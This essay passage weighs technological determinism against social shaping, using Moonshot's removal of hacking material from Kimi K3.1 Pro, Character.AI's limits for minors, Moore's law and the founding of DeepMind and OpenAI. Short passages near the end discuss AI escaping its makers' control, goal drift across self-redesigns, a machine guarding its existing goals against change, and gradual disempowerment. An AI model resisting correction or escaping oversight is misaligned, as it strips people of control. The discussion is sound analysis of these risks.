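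An example he had used in 1980 shows the problem. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester, and plant breeders produced tomatoes tough enough to survive it. Only large farms could afford the machine. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. A historian who studied the people arguing over the design would find engineers, breeders and big growers, but probably few tomato pickers.

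Kline and Pinch reply that the members of a group usually have more in common than their opinion of a machine. The members of one group, for instance, all thought the Ordinary unsafe, but they were also all women. So a historian can start with people who were likely to be left out, such as women or African Americans, and then look for their part in the story. Kline and Pinch also concede that the original method said little about power and about how technology changes social groups, and they designed the car study to address both faults.

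This answer is fair where excluded people left some trace, as farm women did in letters to newspapers and in interviews, but less convincing where they left none. It also doesn't answer Winner's complaint about judgment, because a study can describe how the car affected farm women without saying whether the change was good. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* raises a related doubt from within the field about whether the method deals adequately with the group conflicts that are supposed to drive development.

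Constructivists, in turn, criticize Winner. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* lists his 1977 book, along with Ellul's, among philosophical works that assume a determinist view of technological change, and reports that sociologists find this view empirically inadequate. The two sides are partly asking different questions, since Pinch and Bijker study why a machine took the form it did and Winner is concerned with whom it affects.

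### Moonshot removes hacking from Kimi's training

AI systems also have relevant groups, and the effect of a deliberate choice is sometimes easier to measure than it was with bicycles. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model improves by practising tasks in hundreds of fields.

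The model's ability to break into software grew as this training increased. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. The company removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems a little generous, since security exercises probably teach some of the same skills, whatever the company intended.

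Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without this material. Each version got a short hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds the scores of two other models for comparison.

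| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |

The new model gained 47.7 points on its predecessor. It would have gained 57.2 without the removal, so Moonshot's decision took away about a sixth of the improvement. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the released model fails at 19 per cent of the tasks instead of 9.5 per cent, twice as many. Points near the top of a test are hard to gain, so a small change in the score can reflect a larger change in ability.

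The experiment measures the effect of one choice while holding the others fixed, so the one-sixth figure is not society's whole share of AI's hacking ability. People also caused the other five-sixths, since Moonshot decided to train the model much harder and to make it very good at coding. Moonshot could also have trained the model less or kept its files private.

The experiment does show a limit on what a company can choose, however. Finding a flaw in a program and fixing it both require a good understanding of code, so a model that programs very well also has much of the skill needed to hack. Moonshot could remove the lessons in hacking but not the general skill. In this respect, the makers of a language model have less freedom than bicycle builders, who could lower the seat without making the wheels worse.

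The removal had an even smaller effect on the capability available to attackers. Without it, the best open model in the table would have solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks. With it, anyone looking for a free hacking tool could still use DeepSeek's model, which solved 85.7 per cent. Moonshot's model lost 9.5 points, but the best score available to an attacker fell by only 4.8. Vinge would have recognised the pattern of a competitor supplying what one developer holds back.

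*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a further reason not to overrate the change. Kimi was the first open model to do about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated computer networks, though neither could complete the institute's hardest test. In July the institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and the new results suggest that the gap has broadly held. The gap might have narrowed if Moonshot had published the unfiltered version, but the filter did not noticeably widen it.

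Moonshot's stated aim was modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A limit of this kind rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so it controls which company releases a new capability first but not how far capabilities eventually advance.

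Government pressure may also have influenced Moonshot. About a week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that search for software flaws. The draft came too late to affect how Moonshot trained the model, though the company may have expected it. In the United States, the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips, and the accusation gave the company another reason to appear responsible. None of this establishes why Moonshot acted, and its own explanation may be true.

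Publishing the model's files gave users more power than the farmers had. Anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, including on the material that Moonshot took out. Ford could threaten its dealers and cancel warranties, but Moonshot cannot recall a downloaded file. Critics of singularitarianism usually mention users as a check on the people who build technology, but in this case some users could undo the builder's precaution.

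### Companion chatbots and minors

Outsiders had a much clearer effect on companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend, partner or fictional character. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a leading provider, after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. Other families also sued. That December the company introduced a separate model for teenagers, designed to avoid romantic and other sensitive material, and began to notify users who had been chatting for an hour.

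Pinch and Bijker's steps fit this dispute well. Many teenagers saw the chatbot as a friend or a game, and the company presented it as entertainment. The parents saw a dangerous product. This difference mattered legally because American law makes it easier to sue over a defective product than over harmful speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Garcia's main claims to proceed, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, so no jury decided between the two descriptions.

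Legislators acted before the courts had finished. A California law, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. For users they know to be minors, companies must also make clear that the companion is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions.

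Later that October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and promised better age checks. The California law did not require such a ban, but two senators had just introduced a federal bill that would have. Character.AI cited questions from regulators and news reports among its reasons. It also said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could ban these conversations without losing most of its business.

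The lawsuits and the California law changed the product within about a year, much faster than steamboat passengers got safe boilers. The law applies to every company that offers companions in the state, so a careful company does not automatically lose customers to a careless one. Moonshot lacked that protection when it acted alone. However, a teenager can still lie about her age or confide in a general-purpose chatbot, and neither the lawsuits nor the law stopped companies from making language models better at imitating a friend.

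Winner's question about who is excluded also applies here. Parents, companies, judges and legislators all helped decide what teenagers could use, but teenagers had very little say. Some teenagers were plainly in danger, while others lost conversations they valued. An account that treated "families" as a single relevant group would miss the disagreement between parent and child.

### Where people stepped in

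People intervened at different stages in these cases, and the stage affected how much they could change.

| Stage | Cars on farms | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Companion chatbots for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Manufacturers began to design for farmers | Moonshot still wanted an excellent coding model, but set a limit on hacking | Companies still offered companionship |
| Training data | Does not apply | Moonshot removed hacking material | The lawsuits and the California law left it to the companies |
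| Design | Small firms sold kits, and larger ones sold tractors and trucks | Moonshot kept the same underlying model | Character.AI made a separate model for teenagers, and California required break reminders |
| Use | Farmers ran saws and pumps | Anyone can retrain the published files | Character.AI limited teenagers' hours |
| Withdrawal | A few counties banned cars, without lasting success | Nobody can recall the files | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s |

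Parents and legislators influenced companion chatbots most after the products were on sale and families could point to a child they believed a chatbot had harmed. Even then, companies kept offering companionship to adults. Moonshot itself removed the hacking material before publishing the files, and it kept its goal of building a model that could do a programmer's work. Customers who pay for such models give the company a good reason to build a better one.

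## How expecting the singularity changes what gets built

Parents, legislators and companies changed chatbots after seeing what the products did. People can also influence a technology before it exists by forecasting it and persuading others to act on the forecast. If forecasts of the singularity are self-fulfilling in this way, the forecasters have been shaping technology, even those who described its course as fixed.

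### How a belief makes itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, explained the idea with an imaginary bank. In 1932 the bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some believe the rumour and withdraw their money, and the growing queue alarms the rest. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails, which seems to confirm the rumour. Merton warned that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the beginning.

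Halley's comet, by contrast, keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers predict. In another of Merton's examples, two nations consider war "inevitable" and arm themselves against each other, and the growing stockpiles help to bring the war about. He also noted that a prophecy can defeat itself by changing how people behave. Yudkowsky hopes his recent warnings will do this by persuading governments to prevent the disaster he predicts.

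Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first, which is hard to check for a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks instead whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For example, a pupil may do well because her teacher thinks she is gifted and teaches her better. If the pupil would have done as well with a teacher who thought her mediocre, the belief made no difference.

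Biggs adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what causes the outcome. Depositors in a panic, for example, don't realise that they are ruining the bank themselves. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but Biggs excludes this custom because the drivers know that this is the reason.

### How Moore's law became a target

Moore's law is the singularitarians' favourite trend and the best-known example of a self-fulfilling prophecy about technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, plotted five points and forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, to 65,000 in 1975. He reasoned that putting more components on a chip makes each component cheaper until too many chips have faults, and that better manufacturing was raising that limit each year.

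Moore's forecast proved fairly accurate, but in 1975 he slowed the rate to one doubling every two years. Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law has seemed so reliable partly because people kept revising it. Hardly anyone treated it as a target then, so belief in the law can explain very little of the early growth. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think "anyone was paying any attention to it".

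Competition from Japan then made it hard for chipmakers to slow down. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme, and Japanese firms were soon competing with American ones to sell the "64K" generation of memory chips. The first companies to market could expand production quickly, which lowered their costs. Latecomers had to match falling prices despite their higher costs.

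Most American firms reached the market almost two years after the Japanese because they used techniques intended for the following generation and ran into unexpected problems. The Japanese had improved their older designs instead, and by 1983 they controlled three-quarters of the world market for this kind of memory. A firm could therefore lose its customers by trying to get ahead of the industry's pace as well as by falling behind it. Firms would have felt this pressure even if they didn't believe in Moore's law, because they were competing with their rivals' release dates.

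Belief in Moore's law became more important in the 1990s, when chip makers based shared plans on it. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, the historian Christophe Lécuyer (2020) argues that Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also established a national roadmap, which the Semiconductor Industry Association published in 1994 and 1997, and later an international one.

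A machine that prints finer circuits is of little use until another company sells a coating that works with it, and both products take years to develop. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that these companies need a common target because they cannot see all of one another's research. The chip industry's international roadmap gave them benchmarks for almost every part of the manufacturing process. Even chief executives felt they had to keep to the schedule, because they believed their suppliers and competitors would.

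Moore eventually said that his law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had argued more generally that steady patterns of technical change persist partly because engineers and investors believe they will. He also complained that scholars studied the effects of Moore's law but treated the trend itself as natural and hardly ever looked for its causes. Kelly, the former Wired editor whose "laws" Winner criticised, thinks instead that the trend is inherent in the materials, and that people can therefore do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down.

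The history supports MacKenzie better than Kelly, but belief played a smaller part than the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" suggests. Falling costs drove the early growth, Japanese competition forced companies to keep up the pace, and the roadmaps then helped many separate companies do so. By Biggs's standard, the managers who wrote the roadmaps were more like drivers keeping left than like panicking depositors, because they knew they were setting a target. The people who misunderstood the cause were mostly outsiders who took the smooth curve for a law of nature.

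### Why the roadmap ended

A shared target is useful only while engineers can find some way to meet it. In 2017, chips with 30 billion transistors still matched Moore's 1975 forecast, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. The match is rather loose, because going from 65,000 components to 30 billion in those 42 years took nearly nineteen doublings, or about one every 27 months instead of every 24.

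Even this rate had become very expensive to maintain. Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Transistors were also approaching the size of atoms, and few companies could still afford the most advanced factories. The industry published its last international roadmap in 2016 and replaced it with a broader plan that covered whole computer systems as well as transistors. Chips kept improving, but the industry no longer planned around one steady rate of shrinking.

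Expecting progress can attract money and help suppliers work together, but it can't make an atom smaller. Similarly, belief can't produce superintelligence if it is impossible, but if it is possible, belief can affect when people build it, who builds it and what precautions they take.

### How DeepMind found its founders and its money

The movement's effect on AI is easiest to trace through Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his forecast of AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He expected this growth to make algorithms that could use it more valuable, which would give people more reason to invent them. Better algorithms would then attract more investment in computers and data.

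Legg expected that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, which would eventually make AGI possible. In 2011 he gave 2028 as the average of his forecast. His reasoning depends on people responding to incentives, as he did himself. His doctoral thesis, which proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's speaker biography *Shane Legg*. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

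Few researchers used the term AGI in 2010, and a company aiming to build it was not an obvious investment. But Peter Thiel had been supporting the Singularity Institute for several years. Keach Hagey reported in Wired in May 2025 that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Thiel around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit, and that Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

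Kurzweil's influence on Legg, which Legg himself has described, and Thiel's investment are both well documented, but how much difference they made has to be inferred. Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines long before he met Yudkowsky, and he might have found the money elsewhere, perhaps later or on worse terms.

Legg also finds the question difficult. He thinks DeepMind has accelerated AI, but perhaps only "a bit", because several groups often reach the same idea at about the same time. He points out that DeepMind did not create ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that helped attract investment to the field. He is more confident about DeepMind's influence on safety research, and hopes it gave that work some credibility. When he first tried to hire people for it, they worried about their careers. The first recruit, in about 2013, would only agree to do it part-time.

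### Why OpenAI's founders decided to compete

DeepMind's progress then gave other people a reason to start a rival. In May 2015 Altman told Musk in an email that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

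Altman's argument for starting an AI company uses the inevitability of AI as a premise. Someone who thought that humanity could stop developing AI would have needed a different argument, so this is unusually direct evidence that belief in inevitability helped to create the company.

Once the founders had decided to compete, they also had to look capable of winning. Before they announced OpenAI in December 2015, Musk told them to name a much larger sum than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success "increases every year". By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, expected OpenAI to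 need exponentially more money for hardware each year, and thought it could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

The founders also worried about who would control AGI. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk in an email that they shared his concern about an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also says the founders feared that Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator, according to Windows Central. His account is second-hand, since he joined OpenAI years after it was founded.

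In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman helped found OpenAI, so his account is some evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. But he may have enjoyed giving this credit to a man who wanted his company to stop, and his account of one decision can't show what would have happened without Yudkowsky.

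If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's warnings had nearly the opposite of their intended effect. This is plausible because anyone who warns that a machine could take over the world also tells ambitious readers how powerful its owner might become.

### Whether belief causes the race

The suspicion of Fisher and Severini that competitors' belief in AGI could make it inevitable fits the pattern of Merton's bank fairly closely.

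| Step | Bank run | AI race, according to this argument |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Depositors think the bank will fail | Companies think somebody will soon build AGI |
| Action | They withdraw their money | They raise money and hire researchers to be first |
| Changed conditions | The bank runs out of cash, and others join the queue | AI improves faster, and rivals feel they must hurry too |
| Apparent confirmation | The failure seems to prove the rumour | Rapid progress seems to prove that nobody could have stopped it |

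Winner worried in MIT Technology Review that ordinary people would give up, while Fisher and Severini are concerned with powerful people who try harder. The two effects can reinforce each other, since a company faces fewer obstacles when its potential opponents have given up.

Each competitor in such a race can say "somebody will build it" and be right about the others, yet overlook its own part in the race. Altman had good reason to expect Google to keep developing AI no matter what he did. But once OpenAI existed, Google had one more rival to worry about, and anyone else deciding whether to compete could cite one more company as a reason to do so.

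Technology and Society gives a historical example of a race that began with a warning. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which said that a new type of extremely powerful bomb might be possible and drew attention to Germany's interest in uranium. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany could. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, and Einstein later deeply regretted signing the letter. The Americans' fear was reasonable given what they knew, which is partly why such races are so hard to avoid.

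Profit and military demand might have produced an AI race without any singularitarians. They had done something similar for chips long before anyone wrote a roadmap. The American government bought every integrated circuit produced in 1962 and 72 per cent of those produced in 1965, largely for missiles and spacecraft. By 2015 Google and Facebook were spending so heavily on AI that Musk thought $100 million would look feeble by comparison. Both companies had reasons to spend that were unrelated to superintelligence, such as improving search results and advertising.

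Some of OpenAI's later decisions also look like ordinary business. In an October 2022 email to the board, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman said he wanted to release a small language model before OpenAI's competitor Stability or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

These examples show that companies would have competed over AI anyway. They are weaker evidence that companies would have competed to build AGI, or done so this early. Google's spending in 2015 was not wholly independent of the movement, because it included DeepMind, whose founders had found an early investor through Yudkowsky's circle. Companies can also make plenty of money from separate programs for search, translation and medical scans. It was unusual to aim instead for one system that could do everything,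 at a time when such a system had no customers.

Profit also depends on belief more than the objection assumes. A company that builds a data centre before it has enough customers to pay for it is acting on a forecast, and so are its lenders. Biggs discusses investment bubbles, in which money from new investors pays high returns to earlier ones and so makes the original promise look true. This works only for a time, because the investment eventually has to produce something of value. The comparison is only partial, since AI companies have real products and customers, but raising a great deal of money for AGI still does not prove that AGI will repay it. Military planners depend on forecasts too, since they have to guess what their enemies will be able to build.

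The argument that belief drives the race may reverse cause and effect. Biggs doubts that white Americans denied Black children a good education because they sincerely thought them less intelligent. He suspects that hatred and fear came first and the belief served as an excuse. People who already want to build AGI might likewise call it inevitable because this makes their choice easier to defend. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Altman says of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life," which suggests that he might have taken part even without the threat from Google.

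Any estimate of the effect of Kurzweil's books or Yudkowsky's introductions is partly guesswork, because nobody can rerun the past fifteen years without them. The documents suggest that belief in the singularity helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI earlier than profit alone probably would have, and led both to aim at AGI and take its dangers seriously when most of the industry did not. Commercial competition was likely to produce powerful AI eventually, and Legg thinks much of what happened would have happened "before too long anyway". Even a few years' difference, though, could matter a great deal to people trying to make the technology safe.

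### Singularitarians as people who shape technology

Axios reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several other leading researchers are leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to accelerate and eventually automate machine learning research. They are trying to build the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. If they succeed, machines will improve machines partly because people read about the possibility, found it plausible and left their jobs to work on it.

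This supports the critics' view that people shape technology, including the technology that singularitarians consider hardest to resist. But it also shows that many singularitarians have not neglected this influence in practice. They organised conferences, found donors, founded companies and argued about safety, all of which makes sense only if people can affect the outcome. Yudkowsky made this point in 2000. The charge of neglect fits Kurzweil's theory better, because his model of growing computing power does not account for readers like Legg, who study the curve and then help to extend it.

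A few founders and donors influenced which companies existed and what they tried to build, while most people who would have to live with the results had never heard of the Singularity Institute. Critics who want the public to have more say can therefore cite the movement's success as an example of how much a small, determined group can change.

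## When technology may escape social influence

A determinist can accept that a few founders and donors influenced AI and still think their influence matters little, because somebody else might have built much the same machines a few years later. The best replies to the critique of singularitarianism grant that people shape technology, but hold that competition undoes most of their choices or that human influence will end once machines do the designing.

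### Why competition matters more at large scales

In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile technological determinism with the social construction of technology. He noted that scholars mostly use "determinism" dismissively, but he thought each approach could be right at its own scale. A historian who studies a few bicycle makers sees people arguing, choosing and changing their minds, while someone who compares continents over centuries sees nearly every state acquire firearms, railways and electricity, whatever its religion or politics.

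Dafoe attributes the difference to military and economic competition. If a new technology makes countries richer or stronger in war, those that decline it lose trade, territory or independence, or copy their rivals out of fear. Eventually nearly every surviving country has the technology, though each could have refused it at the start. As with the two petrol stations, people make all the decisions, but those who refuse lose out so reliably that who makes the decisions hardly affects the outcome.

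Restraint can be much less likely across many countries than in one. Suppose twenty countries are able to develop a dangerous technology, and each has a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year. A single country has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without starting, so a historian of that country could fairly say that its politics made a difference. The chance that all twenty refrain is 36 per cent in the first year and about 1 in 28,500 over ten years.

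This calculation assumes that the countries decide independently. If they signed a treaty that let them inspect one another, and it had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of ten years without the technology would go back up to 60 per cent. Dafoe's argument is therefore strongest when there are many competitors and they can't watch each other. Unlike Vinge's argument, it depends on how strong the competition is in a particular case, which anyone can check.

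Competition also favours only technologies that help whoever adopts them. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would not make their country stronger. Countries might still race to build one if the benefits came before the danger.

### Japan's guns

Japan seems to be a counterexample, because it apparently gave up a decisive weapon for more than two centuries. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, Japanese smiths soon copied them, and by 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga was using large numbers of gunners in battle. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then largely went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who came to power in 1603, restricted gunmaking to workshops they could control. Perrin thought that the large warrior class disliked guns and valued the sword as a symbol, and that Japan could manage without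 better firearms because its islands were hard to invade.

Historians of Japan have objected that the country never really gave up the gun. The shoguns and regional lords kept guns in their armouries, schools went on teaching gunnery, and villagers used guns to keep boar and deer off their crops. Japan was largely at peace after 1638, so its rulers had little reason to improve any weapon. They also had an obvious reason to keep gunmaking out of their rivals' hands. On this reading, a government monopolised a technology during a long peace, rather than a society rejecting one.

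Both versions count against the strong form of determinism, because Japanese guns changed little for two centuries while European ones kept improving. But neither is much of a problem for Dafoe. The shoguns had ended the wars at home and faced no serious threat from abroad, so Japan lacked the competition his theory relies on.

In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships, some of them powered by steam, to demand that Japan open its ports. British ships bombarded the capital of the Satsuma domain in 1863, and a Western fleet destroyed the shore guns of another domain, Chōshū, a year later. Both domains then bought Western weapons. Chōshū defeated the shogun's larger army in 1866, and in 1868 the two domains led the overthrow of the shogunate, the government that had restricted gunmaking.

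Dafoe's theory predicts this, though rifles were only part of the reason. Chōshū had also recruited commoners and drilled them in new ways. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, treats both organisational reform and new technology as active forces in these years, and argues that the fighting was more than a by-product of political upheaval. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Europe and Japan, suggests that this happens because the determinist account of gunpowder is simple and clear, while its critics offer messier explanations and have not agreed on one.

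*“Opening” Japan*, on the history blog History in the Margins, credits Japan's transformation to its own leaders rather than to Perry. China's rulers had faced British gunboats more than ten years earlier but reformed much more slowly, so foreign pressure did not determine how or when a country would respond. Leaders had real choices, but competition determined the consequences. China's delay led to its defeat in a war with Japan in 1895.

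AI developers today are more like Satsuma and Chōshū than like isolated Japan. But the two domains could buy rifles from any willing merchant, while only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments that want to restrain AI have fewer suppliers to watch.

### How large systems gain momentum

The historian Thomas P. Hughes, who studied electric power networks, thought that a technological system is easy to shape when it is young and becomes harder to shape as it grows. He defined such a system as the machines together with the companies, laws, trained engineers and customers that go with them. As the system expands, more people depend on it for their work or have money tied up in it, and it begins to shape society more than society shapes it. Hughes called this technological momentum.

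One of his examples is a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The United States government started building it during the First World War to power factories that would make nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians spent years arguing over what to do with it. In 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that sold electricity and developed fertiliser.

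Jedlička gives railway gauge, the distance between the rails, as an example of an early decision that can become hard to undo. Britain settled a dispute between rival gauges with a law in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a standard one. Once a country has laid thousands of miles of track, hardly anyone can afford to change the gauge, even if another would have been slightly better.

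Momentum also affects what people believe. Someone who lives miles from the nearest bus stop will probably think of the car as a necessity. Dotson (2015) argues that such constraints and experiences help form citizens' technocratic beliefs, and draws on earlier research into why people come to see some technologies as unavoidable. A determinist may therefore accurately describe how an old technology feels to its users, and be wrong only in supposing that it was always like that.

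Hughes thought momentum could be resisted. When oil prices jumped in 1973, for example, American carmakers came under pressure to build smaller cars after decades of building large ones. But an old system is harder to change than a young one, and people have the most influence early, when they know little about what a technology will do.

AI is young in this sense, though the chip industry behind it is not. Jedlička thinks early choices about training data and rules of behaviour may leave "foundational imprints" on later models. He also expects employees of AI companies, their suppliers and other dependent businesses to form a powerful group that defends further expansion, which would be an example of Hughes's momentum. If he is right, the critics' advice to take part in decisions about AI is good only for a limited time.

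### If machines do the designing

In every history that critics cite, people designed the next version of the technology. Farmers who used their cars to power saws influenced what manufacturers built because other people noticed and saw a market. A singularitarian can accept this history and reply that it will stop being a guide to how technology develops once AI designs AI.

Many AI researchers fear AI self-improvement, according to Fortune (2026), and it has already started. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has reached the threshold it set for AI dramatically speeding up the company's research, and that Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

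People could still have influence in two ways. They might keep control of what the machines need, such as chips, electricity and permission to run, at least until machines could obtain these for themselves. Or the first machines might pass on the goals that people gave them, although this would work only if the goals survived a long series of redesigns. If each redesign had a 1 per cent chance of losing the original goal, the chance of losing it within fifty redesigns would be about 39 per cent. The risk might be much smaller because a machine would have a reason to protect its existing goal, but it would have the same reason if that goal was wrong.

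The reply is a good one about the distant future, but human influence still matters now. If people are about to lose control of the design of technology, their last decisions will matter more than any earlier ones. Dario Amodei reasons in much the same way in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the odds depend on how developers train, test and restrain their models. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that people can influence the risk, since carelessness could make things much worse, but complains that Amodei does not argue for his claim that they can make it very small.

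### Losing influence little by little

People might also lose control without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, the people who did them lose their bargaining power, even if nobody means them any harm.

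The process could spread from one part of society to another. Companies could replace workers and then managers with AI, leaving people with less say in the economy. AI could produce more of what people read and watch, which would affect what they want from politics. A state that collected its revenue from automated businesses and ran on automated offices could ignore citizens who object. Some oil-rich governments are a partial parallel. They have less reason to listen to their citizens because they can pay their bills without taxing them much. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually be unable to reverse the change.

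Farmers, parents and racing cyclists were able to change products because somebody needed their money, labour or consent. If influence comes from being needed, people can lose it when they are no longer needed. This argument is harder for the critics to answer than Kurzweil's curves, because it starts from their own view that people shape technology.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so that people become "relatively static onlookers" to their own decline. He says they barely consider a revolt because they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain one. He also objects that their scenario unfolds in much the same way everywhere. He expects the European Union's protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party's control of China's economy to lead to different results.

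Jedlička expects AI to provoke organised resistance, as earlier machines did. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers attacked threshing machines. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to spoil training data, and the American screenwriters' 2023 campaign for rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the industry or have grown attached to AI companions, and people who have lost work or feel that AI is limiting their freedom.

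Dafoe's historical examples only partly support him. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and textile manufacturers went on mechanising. The Swing rioters had more success, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. But British farmers eventually mechanised threshing, so even this success fits Dafoe's view that local resistance can delay a useful technology without stopping it.

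Jedlička also does not resolve the difficulty that a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI while the studios still needed writers, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a time when employers no longer need anyone. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and depends on whether people organise before they lose their bargaining power. Jedlička warns that societies have escaped earlier technological traps partly by luck, and he accepts that disempowerment could continue for years before a sudden revolt.

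Jedlička's most original suggestion is that expecting a singularity could cause a social upheaval before any technical one. He calls this a "social singularity", which happens when people's responses to the prospect of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect how society develops, uses or governs it. Ordinary protest or delay does not count. A social singularity could prevent the technological one, making the forecast self-defeating, or it could fail, and the technological singularity would follow anyway. Jedlička doesn't say how large a response has to be, so his idea is hard to test. The events of 2026 give some sense of how far anticipation has gone.

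### Whether AI companies can slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes Dafoe's mechanism in their own industry. It says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of that automation. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not ask for a stop or a pause.

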